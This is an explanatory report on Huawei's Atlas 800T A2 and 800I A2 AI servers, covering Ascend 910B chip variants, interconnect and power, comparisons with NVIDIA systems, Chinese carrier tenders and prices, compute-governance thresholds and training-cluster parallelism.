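# Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 and 800I A2 servers: specifications, prices, purchases and performance

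## What the two servers are and how to read their specifications

The Atlas 800T A2 and Atlas 800I A2 are artificial-intelligence servers from the Chinese technology company Huawei. Huawei sells the 800T A2 for training (fitting a model to data) and the 800I A2 for inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Each server has eight Ascend 910B processors. Huawei calls these neural processing units (NPUs), and they do the job that graphics processors (GPUs) do in a server with NVIDIA chips. The natural comparison is with NVIDIA's HGX, an eight-GPU board that other companies build into complete servers.

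Both servers reached the Chinese market from 2023. Their specifications are hard to establish. "Ascend 910B", the name given to their chips, covers a family with different speeds and memory sizes, and Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for it, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power. Most of the available figures come from resellers, software manuals and outside analysts, and some are wrong.

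### Why Huawei built them

In 2019 Huawei released the first Ascend 910 chip, which the Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactured on a 7-nanometer process. A year later the US Department of Commerce applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule to Huawei. This export control, which also covers companies outside the United States, effectively barred foreign foundries from making Huawei's chips. Huawei then redesigned the 910 as the 910B, to be made by SMIC, a foundry in mainland China. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied technical documents on the chips and on more than 20 servers. The 910B first appears in documents from October 2022, and CSET thinks Huawei probably did not market it to outsiders before early 2023.

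It is a little unclear how much of the silicon is made in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* says SMIC "allegedly" manufactures the 910B. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, reports that Huawei stockpiled chip dies before controls took effect and that TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of US rules. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, also point to die stockpiles and continued TSMC production. The number of Ascend servers sold is therefore a poor measure of what SMIC can make.

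The redesigned 910B has 20 to 25 active AI cores, the blocks that do the arithmetic, while the first 910 had 30 to 32. CSET suggests that either SMIC's process left too many cores faulty or Huawei designed a die with fewer cores to fit more chips on a wafer. The die photographs that Tom's Hardware discusses show fewer cores on the 910B, which supports the second explanation, though poor yields could still explain why some variants have 20 working cores and others 25.

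Huawei's *Ascend Product Overview* places the A2 machines between the older Atlas 800 training servers (models 9000 and 9010) and the A3 series. The A3 machines use the Ascend 910C, a package of two dies, and connect to form a "SuperPoD", Huawei's term for a unit in which many more than eight NPUs share one fast internal network. According to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, the first A3 SuperPoD dates from March 2025, and the next generation, the Ascend 950, was in commercial use by September 2026. The A2 servers are therefore two generations behind. The most similar current server is the Atlas 650E, which is air-cooled and has eight Ascend 950DT chips.

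### Inside the chassis

Servermall, a reseller, publishes the fullest public parts lists in *Huawei Atlas 800T A2 8SFF+2NVMe* and *Huawei Atlas 800I A2 8SFF+ 2SFF/NVMe*. Both servers are air-cooled 4U machines, 17.5 cm high and 79 cm deep, with eight fan modules. Each server has four Kunpeng 920 processors, Huawei's own Arm-based CPUs, which prepare data and run the operating system. Each CPU has 64 cores at 2.6 GHz and a power rating of 180 W. The listed configurations include 512 GB of ordinary memory, eight SATA drive bays and two faster NVMe bays. The CPUs connect to the NPUs over PCIe 4.0.

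The server connects to others through eight network ports, each running at 200 gigabits per second. They use RoCE, which moves data directly between the memories of different servers over Ethernet. The ports serve the NPUs, since the operator looks up a separate network address for each of the eight NPUs during setup, according to vLLM Ascend's *多节点分布式处理(DeepSeek)*, a guide to running one model across two A2 servers. China Telecom's training cluster also had eight NPUs per node and 200-gigabit RoCE links between nodes, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). The older Atlas 800 (model 9000) had eight ports at half that speed.

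Servermall lists the training server (800T A2) and the inference server (800I A2) with the same chassis, CPUs, number of NPUs, ports and power supplies. They differ widely in price, and also in software, with MindSpeed for training on the first and MindIE for serving models on the second. Huawei states that its training products also support inference, and its *Atlas 800I A2 Inference Server User Guide* (2025) lists "deep learning model development" among the uses of the 800I A2. The T and the I mark intended markets, and any real difference in hardware must be in which version of the 910B Huawei has fitted.

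### "910B" is at least four chips

CSET identified four variants, 910B1 to 910B4. It calculated the peak speed of each in FP16, the 16-bit number format common in AI work, with one formula:

peak TFLOPS = 8,704 operations per cycle per core × active cores × clock in GHz ÷ 1,000

One TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, and one PFLOPS is a thousand TFLOPS. The 910B3 has 20 cores running at 1.8 GHz, and each core performs 8,704 operations per clock cycle, which gives 8,704 × 20 × 1.8 ÷ 1,000, or 313 TFLOPS. Eight of these chips give 2.5 PFLOPS. The last two columns of the table describe HBM, the high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor.

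| Variant | Active cores | Clock (GHz) | Peak FP16 (TFLOPS) | HBM (GB) | HBM bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B1 | 25, later 24 | about 1.84 (inferred, 25 cores) | 400 | 64 | 1,600 |
| 910B2 | 24 (inferred) | 1.8 | 376 (inferred) | 64 | 1,600 |
| 910B3 | 20 | 1.8 | 313 | 64 | 1,600 |
| 910B4 | 20 | 1.65 | 280 | 32 | 800 |

The inferred entries come from working backwards through CSET's formula. The 910B2 entry starts from 376 TFLOPS, which *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* uses for the Ascend 910B as if it were a single chip. This figure and the better-known 400 TFLOPS are probably both correct, but for different chips, because 24 cores at 1.8 GHz give exactly 376. The paper instead treats the 6 percent gap as a margin of error.

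CSET also had to resolve problems with some of the clock speeds. Huawei's documents list the 910B3 at 1.65 GHz, which would make it no faster than the 910B4, so CSET used 1.8 GHz, which fits the stated 313 TFLOPS. The documents list both 1.5 and 1.65 GHz for the 910B4, and CSET chose the value that gives a result closer to the stated performance.

The first generation of chips, made at TSMC, included models called "Ascend 910 B" and "910 B Pro", so a tender or invoice with a space before the B may refer to the older chip rather than the 910B.

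CSET also found that a quarter of the advertised performance gain between generations came from a change in how Huawei counted. The best chip's rated performance rose from 320 TFLOPS for the first 910 to 400 for the 910B. Of those 80 TFLOPS, 40 came from a higher clock speed and 20 from a second vector unit in each core (the vector unit handles element-by-element operations, while the matrix unit does most of the computation). The other 20 came from including the vector units in the 910B's total, because Huawei had counted only the matrix units for the first 910. Under the new method, the first 910 would have been rated at 340 TFLOPS.

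Huawei's test manual supports this. In *Computing Power Test*, the tool runs both matrix and vector multiplications on A2 training products, but only matrix multiplications on the older Atlas training products. Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server*, the datasheet for the older model 9000, lists up to 2.56 PFLOPS. That is slightly more than eight 910B3s deliver on paper, even though the older figure leaves out the vector units. Compared with the older server, a 910B3 server has twice the memory, about 30 percent more memory bandwidth, twice the network capacity, and vector units that are less likely to slow down the matrix units.

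### Working out which variant a server holds

Huawei's user guide for the 800I A2 gives the processor only as "Ascend 910", but the computing-power manual includes a sample result for a whole server of 2,509.7 TFLOPS. That is 313.7 for each of eight NPUs, which matches the 910B3 almost exactly. The sample also lists 360 million executions. At the tool's default of 6 million per core, that makes 60 cores, which matches the 910B3's 20 matrix cores and 40 vector cores. The same calculation gives 84 cores for the manual's Ascend 950 sample, and Lockwood lists a version of that chip with 28 matrix and 56 vector cores, so the method seems sound. Huawei does not name the server in the sample, so this is good evidence that it sells eight-NPU machines with the 910B3 and weaker evidence that every 800T A2 is one.

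The 800I A2 comes with either 32 GB or 64 GB of memory per NPU. AISBench's *Evaluating DeepSeek-R1's Mathematical Capabilities Based on Ascend 800I-A2* specifies 64 GB, and vLLM Ascend's guide is written for "Atlas 800 A2" nodes with eight 64 GB NPUs. Of the variants CSET lists, only the 910B4 has 32 GB, so a 32 GB machine very likely uses that chip, which would give the server 256 GB and 2.2 PFLOPS in total. A 64 GB machine could use any of the other three, or a later variant that CSET doesn't list.

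The sources disagree on memory bandwidth. Servermall lists 64 GB per NPU and 800 GB/s for both servers. CSET found 1,600 GB/s on every 64 GB variant, because those chips carry four 16 GB memory stacks at about 400 GB/s each. The 910B4 carries two stacks, which gives about 800 GB/s. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on atomic simulation, also lists 64 GB and 1.6 TB/s for each die in the later two-die Ascend package. Servermall has most likely paired the capacity of one variant with the bandwidth of another. Its list of number formats is also unreliable, since it omits BF16, a 16-bit format widely used in training that Huawei's manual lists for A2 products.

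The error matters because an NPU generating text has to read the model's weights from memory for each step, so halving the bandwidth roughly halves the maximum speed. A buyer can check the machine with Huawei's test tool, ascend-dmi, which prints the chip's name. Its device-to-device mode, described in Huawei's *Bandwidth Test*, measures memory bandwidth directly.

### How the eight NPUs talk to each other

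The NPUs inside the server exchange data over HCCS, Huawei's counterpart to NVIDIA's NVLink. Servermall lists a bandwidth of 392 GB/s per NPU for the 800I A2. The wiring determines whether one NPU can send data to another at close to that rate.

The A2's 392 GB/s is probably the total for seven links of 56 GB/s, since each NPU in a group of eight has seven neighbors. AMD calculates the total for its MI300X accelerator the same way, as seven links of 128 GB/s. Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server*, the product page for the Atlas 650E, provides better evidence. For one server with eight NPUs, it lists 784 GB/s per NPU, which is seven links of 112 GB/s and exactly twice the A2's figure. For two servers joined in a 16-NPU "full mesh", where every NPU has a direct link to every other, it lists 1.68 TB/s per NPU, which is fifteen links of 112 GB/s.

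The bandwidth manual also suggests direct wiring. On the Atlas 200T A2 Box16, which holds two groups of eight NPUs, the tool can test traffic between the groups only for NPUs in matching positions, such as 0 and 8. A switch would not normally cause that restriction. All of this evidence is indirect, but seven direct links of 56 GB/s is by far the most likely layout.

If the 392 GB/s counts both directions, as Huawei's figures for the 650E do, then one NPU can send data to one neighbor at 28 GB/s. NVIDIA's eight-GPU systems connect the GPUs through switch chips, so a GPU can use its full bandwidth to communicate with any one other GPU. The datasheet for NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX A100 server lists six switches and 600 GB/s per GPU (NVIDIA (2020)), which is 300 GB/s each way. For the newer Hopper generation, which includes the H100, *Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection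 Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* (2025) gives eighteen links of 200 gigabits per second, or 450 GB/s each way. At these rates, moving one gigabyte between two processors would take about 36 milliseconds on the A2, 3.3 on the A100 and 2.2 on the H100.

The gap is much narrower when all eight NPUs exchange data at once, because all seven of each NPU's links then carry traffic and the A2 has about two-thirds of the A100's bandwidth. The design therefore slows a model spread across the whole server much less than one split over two NPUs, which uses only one of each NPU's seven links. A 200-gigabit network port carries 25 GB/s each way, so two NPUs in different servers can exchange data nearly as fast as two in the same server, latency aside.

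Huawei changed this in the A3 generation. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a node with seven switch chips on board. Huawei's sample test of an A3 SuperPoD shows about 329 GB/s one way between any two of eight cards.

### How much power a server draws

Servermall lists a "maximum system power" of 10.4 kW for each server, which is the combined capacity of its four 2.6 kW power supplies. The supplies work in 2+2 redundancy, where two must be able to carry the full load alone, so the server has to stay below 5.2 kW for the redundancy to work.

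An estimate from the components gives a similar figure. In a stress test in Huawei's *Power Consumption Test*, eight NPUs at full use drew about 350 W each, or 2.8 kW together. The four CPUs add 0.7 kW. Memory, fans, drives, network hardware and conversion losses add to that 3.5 kW, which suggests that a loaded server draws between 4 and 5.2 kW. The upper end is safer for planning a rack, because Huawei gave a maximum of 5.6 kW for the older model 9000, which has the same number of CPUs and NPUs. The DGX A100 has a maximum of 6.5 kW.

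In the stress test, all eight chips draw within half a watt of 350 W while their clocks vary between 1.5 and 1.6 GHz. This looks like a power cap, with each chip slowing down to stay under it. Huawei masks the chip's name and the test also runs on A3 machines, so these may not be 910B3s. If they are, a load this heavy would cut their peak from 313 to roughly 270 TFLOPS.

### The paper comparison with NVIDIA

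The table compares two A2 configurations with three HGX systems. The A100 and H100 speeds are the ones CSET uses. The H100's memory figures are the same as those *SMC-AI* gives for the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower links. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes the H20, a later chip for China, as a degraded H200. The H20 row uses the commonly reported figures of 148 TFLOPS, 96 GB and 4 TB/s per GPU.

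| System (eight processors) | Peak FP16 (PFLOPS) | Total memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth per processor (TB/s) | Link bandwidth per processor, both directions (GB/s) | One-way bandwidth between two processors (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas A2, 910B3 | 2.5 | 512 | 1.6 | 392 | 28 (inferred) |
| Atlas A2, 910B4 | 2.2 | 256 | 0.8 | 392 | 28 (inferred) |
| HGX A100 80 GB | 2.5 | 640 | 2.0 | 600 | 300 |
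| HGX H100 | 7.9 | 640 | 3.35 | 900 | 450 |
| HGX H20 | 1.2 | 768 | 4.0 | 900 | 450 |

These specifications show which models are too large for a server and limit how fast it can run the rest. A model whose weights take up 600 GB will not fit in any A2 server, whatever the software. A model with 70 billion parameters in 16-bit form occupies 140 GB. If it is spread over all eight processors, the server must read all 140 GB to produce one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user. A server with 910B3s can do that at most 91 times a second, and one with 910B4s 46 times. The limit is 114 for the A100 system, 191 for the H100 and 229 for the H20. Compared with the H20 system, the A2 has twice the arithmetic speed but well under half the memory speed, so which is better on paper depends on whether the buyer wants to train models or serve them.

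How close a real workload gets to those peak figures depends on the software, especially CANN, Huawei's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA, and on how much the processors have to wait for each other. The match with the A100 at 2.5 PFLOPS is particularly doubtful as a guide to real performance, because the first Ascend 910 also matched the A100 in its specifications but, according to CSET, fell short in practice.

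## Prices and purchase records: working out what was bought

Chinese public buyers publish the minimum specifications and winning bidders for their server purchases, and sometimes the prices. They seldom name the chip, and Huawei often doesn't bid, because partner companies sell servers with its processors under their own brands. Identifying an Atlas A2 in a tender therefore means matching specifications, software labels and winning bidders.

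### Partner brands and what gives them away

One example of this matching is a 2026 tender from the southern region of Guangxi, whose information center wanted computing services for its government cloud. The center's agent, 广西国力招标有限公司, published a draft, *广西壮族自治区信息中心智能算力服务采购（GXZC2026-G3-001027-GLZB）公开招标文件预公示内容* (2026). The second lot describes several kinds of eight-processor server without mentioning Ascend. A bidder, the carrier China Mobile's Guangxi subsidiary, then had to declare which Chinese-made models it was offering. Its declaration, *关于符合本国产品标准的声明函* (2026), uses the same item names as the tender, so the two documents can be compared item by item.

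| Tender item | Units | Minimum FP16 per processor (TFLOPS) | Model offered | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 2 | 4 | 376 | KunTai A924 | Shenzhou Kuntai |
| Server 3 | 1 | 313 | H3C UniServer R5560 G5 A2 | H3C |
| Server 4 | 2 | 280 | Tongfang A800I A2 | Ruantong Computer |

All three items specify four CPUs with at least 48 cores at 2.6 GHz, eight accelerators with 64 GB of memory at 1,600 GB/s, and 200-gigabit ports that come directly from the accelerator modules. This is the layout of an Atlas A2. The peak speeds of two 910B variants are 376 and 313 TFLOPS.

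The KunTai A924 is the surest match. Its maker, 神州鲲泰 (Shenzhou Kuntai, a subsidiary of the distributor Digital China), describes it as a training server based on Kunpeng and Ascend processors. The Tongfang machine's name is nearly identical to that of the Atlas 800I A2. The only evidence for the H3C machine is its specification and the "A2" suffix, and H3C also sells servers with other companies' chips, but an Arm server with eight 313-TFLOPS processors is very probably a 910B3 machine. "Rebadged" may still be too strong for any of them, because the declaration lists each partner as the manufacturer, at its own address, and a partner could be fitting Huawei's boards into its own chassis.

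The slowest 910B variant in CSET's list, at 280 TFLOPS, has only 32 GB of memory, but Server 4 combines 280 TFLOPS with 64 GB. *项目需求书*, a tender for an AI platform in Shenzhen, specifies the same combination. It calls for ten servers, each with four 48-core Arm CPUs, eight "AI processors", eight 200-gigabit ports and four 2,600-watt power supplies. These specifications are minimums, so a faster chip would also satisfy them, but the same pairing in two unrelated tenders suggests that Huawei later sold the slowest variant with twice the memory.

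Some buyers divide a tender by software, which helps identify the chips. China Mobile split its 2025–26 purchase of inference equipment into "CUDA ecosystem" and "CANN ecosystem" lots. CANN is Huawei's software for Ascend, so a CANN lot is an Ascend purchase whatever the server's brand. But a CANN lot from 2025 could contain A2 servers, newer A3 machines or smaller inference cards. The CUDA label doesn't even identify the chip's maker, since some Chinese chips can run software written for CUDA.

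"Domestic" is the least useful label for working out what was bought. The Guangxi lot includes six more Chinese servers that are not Atlas A2s. All six are ZTE models in the bid, and they pair x86-compatible CPUs with accelerators that have 96 GB or 32 GB of memory.

### The large tenders

China's three state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, ran the biggest AI-server tenders on record for the A2's main sales period. Most of the figures below come from *中移动公布191亿AI服务器大单，高度重视AI算力投资机会* (陈 and 刘, 2024), a summary of the carriers' notices by two brokerage analysts. The newspaper 中国证券报 (2024) gives matching unit counts and adds the 1,204 servers of September 2023. The 2025 row is from Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025).

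| Date | Buyer | AI servers | Value (yuan) | Winners | Implied price per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | China Mobile | 1,204 | not given | not given | none |
| Oct 2023 | China Telecom | 4,175, of which 1,977 Kunpeng-based | over 8.4 billion | xFusion, Inspur, H3C, Huakun Zhenyu and others | none (mixed hardware) |
| Feb 2024 | China Mobile | 1,250 | not given | Kunlun, Huakun Zhenyu, FiberHome, Digital China | none |
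| Apr 2024 | China Unicom | 2,503 | 2.05 billion "average" bid | Kunlun, Powerleader, Hongxin, Changjiang | unclear |
| May 2024 | China Mobile | 7,994 | 19.1 billion before tax | Kunlun, Huakun Zhenyu, Powerleader, Baixin, Changjiang, Shenzhou Kuntai, Xiangjiang Kunpeng | 2.39 million before tax |
| Sept 2025 | China Mobile (CANN lots) | not given | about 3.4 billion with tax | Kunlun, Huakun Zhenyu, Changjiang and others | none |

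Only one row of the table gives a usable price. China Telecom's 8.4 billion yuan tender for 4,175 servers works out to about 2 million yuan per server, but more than half of those servers were not Kunpeng-based, and the tender also covered 1,182 InfiniBand network switches, a market NVIDIA dominates.

China Unicom's figure of 2.05 billion yuan is harder to interpret. It works out to about 820,000 yuan for each of the 2,503 servers, a third of what China Mobile agreed to pay per server a month later. Before the bids came in, 马 and 袁 (2024), in *联通开展 AI 服务器采购，运营商加大算力投资*, had estimated 4 billion yuan for the whole purchase, so the "average" may cover only part of it. The tender also included 688 switches. 数字广西集团's *开标一览表* (2026), a bid for another Guangxi project, prices a Huawei 200-gigabit switch at 780,111 yuan. At that price, the switches would add more than 200,000 yuan per server.

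### Were A2 servers the main hardware?

The carriers sought 17,126 AI servers across the five tenders of 2023 and 2024. There is good evidence that most of these were Ascend machines, but it is based mainly on which companies won the tenders.

Only China Telecom's documents identify a Huawei processor, the Kunpeng CPU. 神州鲲泰 says the servers it supplied in China Telecom's tender use both Kunpeng and Ascend processors. Those 1,977 servers are under 12 percent of the total.

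China Mobile described the 7,994 servers in its May 2024 purchase as "AI training servers for specific scenarios" and did not name the chip. But five of the seven winners, which together took 77 percent of the award, either sold Ascend hardware in other tenders or say their AI servers use it. A sixth has Kunpeng in its name. Inspur, H3C and ZTE, which won China Mobile's CUDA lots in 2025, are not among the winners. This was very likely an Ascend purchase, which in mid-2024 meant the 910B generation.

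Adding the 1,250 servers from February 2024, when the winning bidders were again mostly Ascend partners, raises the share to 66 percent. Adding China Unicom's 2,503 would raise it to 80 percent. The remaining servers are China Mobile's 1,204 from 2023, whose hardware is unidentified, and the non-Kunpeng part of China Telecom's order.

The term "Ascend machines" also covers more than the Atlas 800T A2. The February 2024 tender was for 106 air-cooled and 1,144 liquid-cooled servers. The winners' percentages convert to 512, 376, 256 and 106 machines. Digital China had the smallest share, 106, so it probably supplied all the air-cooled servers. The other 1,144 would have been liquid-cooled models related to the 800T A2, with the same kind of processor.

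So the claim holds for the carriers in 2023 and 2024, with one tender accounting for more than half of the likely Ascend servers. There is little evidence on whether it holds for China's internet companies, which don't have to publish their purchases, and it doesn't hold for some public buyers. The first lot of the same Guangxi project requires ten servers whose processors have at least 180 GB of memory and 1,800 GB/s links, which fits NVIDIA's B200. Another 2026 tender, *中医药人工智能研究中心计算服务器采购* (2026), for a center that applies AI to Chinese medicine, specifies eight 141 GB GPUs that appear to be NVIDIA's H200. The maximum price is 3.705 million yuan, including a switch and software.

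The Guangxi tender also measures computing power in two different ways, so its figures can't be added directly. It lists the first lot at 354 PFLOPS and the second at 35. The first figure is "sparse" performance, which counts multiplications the chip skips when half of the values are zero, and is double the ordinary "dense" figure. The 35 PFLOPS is dense, at least for most of the servers. In dense terms, the seven A2-type servers supply about 19 PFLOPS, which is over half of the second lot but 9 percent of the two lots together.

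### What a server costs

The best available figure for the Chinese price of an A2-generation server is China Mobile's average of 2.39 million yuan, or 2.70 million with 13 percent sales tax. This average includes unspecified "supporting products", so the server alone cost somewhat less.

Itemized contracts are available for servers with NVIDIA's H20. In October 2025 ShanghaiTech University bought 31 eight-GPU H20 servers at 1.25 million yuan each, according to 上海科技大学's *跨学科多模态人工智能计算平台服务器集群（三期）合同书* (2025). Each had 2 TB of system memory and five years of service. In July 2026 it bought 24 more in three configurations, at 1.643 to 1.702 million yuan each, with only 128 or 256 GB of system memory and three years of service (上海科技大学's *跨学科多模态人工智能计算平台服务器集群(四期)* (2026)).

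The real increase was much larger than the difference between those prices. Two of the July configurations are identical except that one has two more 64 GB memory modules and costs 59,000 yuan more. At 29,500 yuan a module, bringing the cheaper server up to the 2 TB of the earlier contract would add 885,000 yuan, for a total of about 2.5 million. The price of a comparable server had roughly doubled in nine months, mostly because of memory. Memory prices matter for the A2 as well, since the Guangxi and Shenzhen tenders require between 1 and 2 TB of system memory, compared with 512 GB in Servermall's configurations.

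The table uses 2.5 PFLOPS and 512 GB of HBM for the A2. Both ShanghaiTech contracts list 1,128 GB for the H20 board, or 141 GB per GPU, so these GPUs are a larger-memory version of the usual 96 GB H20.

| Server | Price | Per PFLOPS | Per GB of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 generation, China Mobile average, May 2024, with tax | 2.70 million yuan | 1.08 million yuan | 5,270 yuan |
| H20, October 2025, with tax | 1.25 million yuan | 1.06 million yuan | 1,110 yuan |
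| H20, July 2026, with tax | 1.64–1.70 million yuan | 1.39–1.44 million yuan | 1,460–1,510 yuan |
| Atlas 800T A2, European asking price, November 2026, before tax | €378,140 | €151,000 | €739 |
| Atlas 800I A2, European asking price, November 2026, before tax | €230,358 | €92,000 | €450 |

China Mobile's 2024 price for the A2 and ShanghaiTech's 2025 price for the H20 were almost the same per unit of computing power, but the A2 cost nearly five times as much per gigabyte of HBM. A buyer who wanted to serve large models and could get H20s therefore had little reason on price to choose the A2. The A2's 2026 price in China, after memory prices rose, is much less certain.

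An estimate of Chinese spending based on Servermall's European prices could be too high or too low. These are asking prices, so they aren't evidence that anyone has paid them, and they cover a single machine with delivery and a five-year warranty, while China Mobile was negotiating for thousands. Servermall lists the 800T A2 at 64 percent more than the 800I A2, although it describes nearly identical hardware for both. At roughly 8 yuan to the euro, the 800T A2 comes to about 3.0 million yuan before tax, well above China Mobile's average, and the 800I A2 to about 1.8 million, well below it.

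### Converting servers to H100-equivalents

Proposals to regulate AI hardware often measure clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match a cluster's peak speed. One proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

An H100 has a dense FP16 peak of 0.989 PFLOPS, so an A2 server at 2.5 PFLOPS is equivalent to about 2.53 H100s. Six servers are equivalent to 15.2 H100s and seven to 17.7, so a cluster needs seven servers to pass the threshold. It would need six with the 376-TFLOPS chip and eight with the 280-TFLOPS chip. The ten servers in the Shenzhen tender would pass the threshold whichever of these chips they use.

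This conversion uses rated speeds and leaves out memory. Six A2 servers, which fall just under the threshold, hold about 3 TB of HBM, while sixteen 80 GB H100s hold 1.3 TB. Rahman argues that developers could train large models across many sites that each stay below the threshold, and that limited memory at each site is one of the main reasons this is inefficient. He recommends thresholds for memory as well as speed, which would matter for A2 servers because they have more memory relative to their speed than H100s do.

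### Common ways to miscount

Multiplying a tender's headline number by 2.5 PFLOPS is only safe if the number refers to AI servers that someone delivered. Often it doesn't.

China Mobile's published total of 7,994 servers is the most it could order under the deal. Shenzhou Kuntai signed its share in August 2024 as a framework agreement for 842 servers, "subject to actual orders", running to the end of August 2025, according to Moomoo's *神州数码:签署中国移动智算中心采购框架协议* (2024). Those 842 servers are 10.53 percent of 7,994, exactly Shenzhou Kuntai's share in the tender result, so the total counts servers China Mobile could order, whether or not it ordered them.

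Some evidence suggests that China Mobile ordered most of the 7,994 servers. The company planned to add at least 7 EFLOPS (thousand PFLOPS) of AI computing in 2024 to reach 17, so it had about 10 at the end of 2023. By mid-2025 it had 33.3 EFLOPS of its own, an increase of about 23. All 7,994 servers would supply 20 EFLOPS. But the company was also installing other AI hardware, and the reports don't give the number format used for these totals, so this is only a plausibility check.

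A winner's bid can be much larger than its contract. In China Telecom's general server tender of October 2024, Shenzhou Kuntai bid 5.93 billion yuan on one lot and won an 11 percent share. The bid must cover the whole lot, so the share is worth about 650 million yuan. If the share alone were worth 5.93 billion, the lot would be worth about 54 billion, but *Telecommunication servers worth billions are officially released!* (Huang, 2024) puts the highest bids at about 17.7 billion.

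The biggest mistake is to count ordinary servers as AI servers. In June 2026 China Telecom chose suppliers for 40,000 servers, of which 28,000 were Arm machines from companies in Huawei's Kunpeng ecosystem. *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* (Liu, 2026) reports that Huawei itself did not bid and that the notices didn't name the processors. These are CPU servers, not Atlas A2s, as the price alone shows. The budget ceiling of 11.55 billion yuan allows 289,000 yuan per server, about an eighth of China Mobile's average for an AI server. *China Telecom’s $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (The Next Web, 2026) nevertheless calls the purchase "an AI-infrastructure order", because AI agents also need a lot of general-purpose computing. Counting the 28,000 Arm servers as A2s would add 70 EFLOPS that don't exist. All three carriers together had a little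 over 100 EFLOPS in 2025.

A count that includes only AI tenders misses some A2-type machines. China Telecom's 2024 tender covered 156,000 mostly general-purpose servers, but the four models Shenzhou Kuntai supplied included the A924 training server and an Ascend inference server.

### The move to SuperPoDs

By 2026 China Mobile was buying Ascend processors in SuperPoDs. In April it bought 6,208 cards for 2.06 billion yuan, and in August another 3,840 for about 1.29 billion before tax, to expand its data center in Hohhot, according to 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026). All four winners in August (Changjiang, Powerleader, Kunlun and Huakun Zhenyu) had also won in the 2024 server tender.

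These purchases are counted in cards, so mistaking cards for servers would overstate them eightfold. The 3,840 cards fill 480 eight-card nodes at about 2.7 million yuan per node, only 13 percent more than China Mobile's average for an eight-processor server in 2024. 快科技 doesn't give the chip generation, but if the cards are two-die Ascend 910Cs, the carrier got twice as many dies per node for slightly more money. In that case, buying new A2 servers at the 2024 price would be hard to justify.

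In September 2026 Huawei said customers had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with the 910C, as TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports. SuperPoDs come in several sizes, so that figure can't be converted into a number of chips.

Smaller public buyers have been slower to switch to newer servers. The Guangxi bid offered A2-type machines in May 2026, more than a year after the first A3 SuperPoD. The Shenzhen tender accepts any server made since the end of 2023, so suppliers can sell old stock.

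## Training clusters: what has been built and how fast it runs

One Atlas A2 server is too small to train a large language model, so buyers join hundreds or thousands of them into a cluster. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu team trained a language model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 NPUs, which fill 1,024 servers. Training a model of this size with the usual Adam optimizer takes about 2.2 TB of memory (roughly 16 bytes per parameter), plus more for intermediate results, while an A2 server with 64 GB NPUs has 0.5 TB.

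The team calls its NPUs only "Ascend" but cites Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 pages for the hardware. The nodes also match the A2's memory and network links. Each node's eight NPUs form a full mesh, which confirms the direct wiring that Huawei's bandwidth figures suggest.

### How the servers share the work

The Pangu team divided the work in three ways. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices of every layer across the eight NPUs in a server. Pipeline parallelism assigns different blocks of layers to eight servers, so one copy of the model occupies 64 NPUs. Data parallelism runs 128 of these copies on different text and combines their updates after every step.

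Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent communication because each NPU computes only part of every layer's result. The NPUs typically exchange those parts four times per layer in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the output of one Pangu Ultra layer is about 100 MB. Sharing it among eight NPUs takes about 0.45 milliseconds over HCCS, assuming 28 GB/s on each link, but would take 3.5 milliseconds over RoCE if the NPUs were in different servers. Four exchanges over RoCE would take 14 milliseconds, while the layer's arithmetic takes only 4.7 milliseconds at a 910B3's peak speed, so the NPUs would spend most of their time waiting.

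RoCE is fast enough for pipeline and data parallelism. Pipeline parallelism passes results only between consecutive blocks of layers. Data parallelism moves about 8 GB per NPU, but only once per step. This transfer takes roughly a third of a second in a step of about five seconds, and the NPUs can do part of it while they compute.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models put much more load on RoCE. They send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different NPUs. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a Huawei model of this kind with 718 billion parameters. Huawei spread the 256 experts in each MoE layer over 32 NPUs in four servers, so tokens have to cross between servers in every such layer.

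To reduce that traffic, the team first copies tokens over RoCE between NPUs in the same position in different servers. Each server then keeps the tokens its own experts need and distributes them over HCCS. In *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same method at China Telecom and measured about 15 percent higher throughput. By also overlapping these exchanges with computation, they cut expert traffic from 30 to 5 percent of total communication time.

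A pipeline also wastes time while it fills and empties. *Pangu Ultra* gives a formula for this:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

Here p is the number of pipeline stages and n is the number of small batches that pass through them in each step. With 8 stages and 16 small batches, the idle share is 7 ÷ 23, or 30 percent. Huawei cut it to 6.8 percent by giving each server six small, separate blocks of layers instead of one large block, which has the same effect as raising n from 16 to 96. Adding servers increases the idle share because each copy of the model gets fewer small batches, and the team can't enlarge the total batch much without harming the training.

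### MFU and training time

Engineers usually judge a training cluster by its model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of its peak arithmetic that goes into useful training work:

MFU = 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of NPUs × peak operations per second per NPU)

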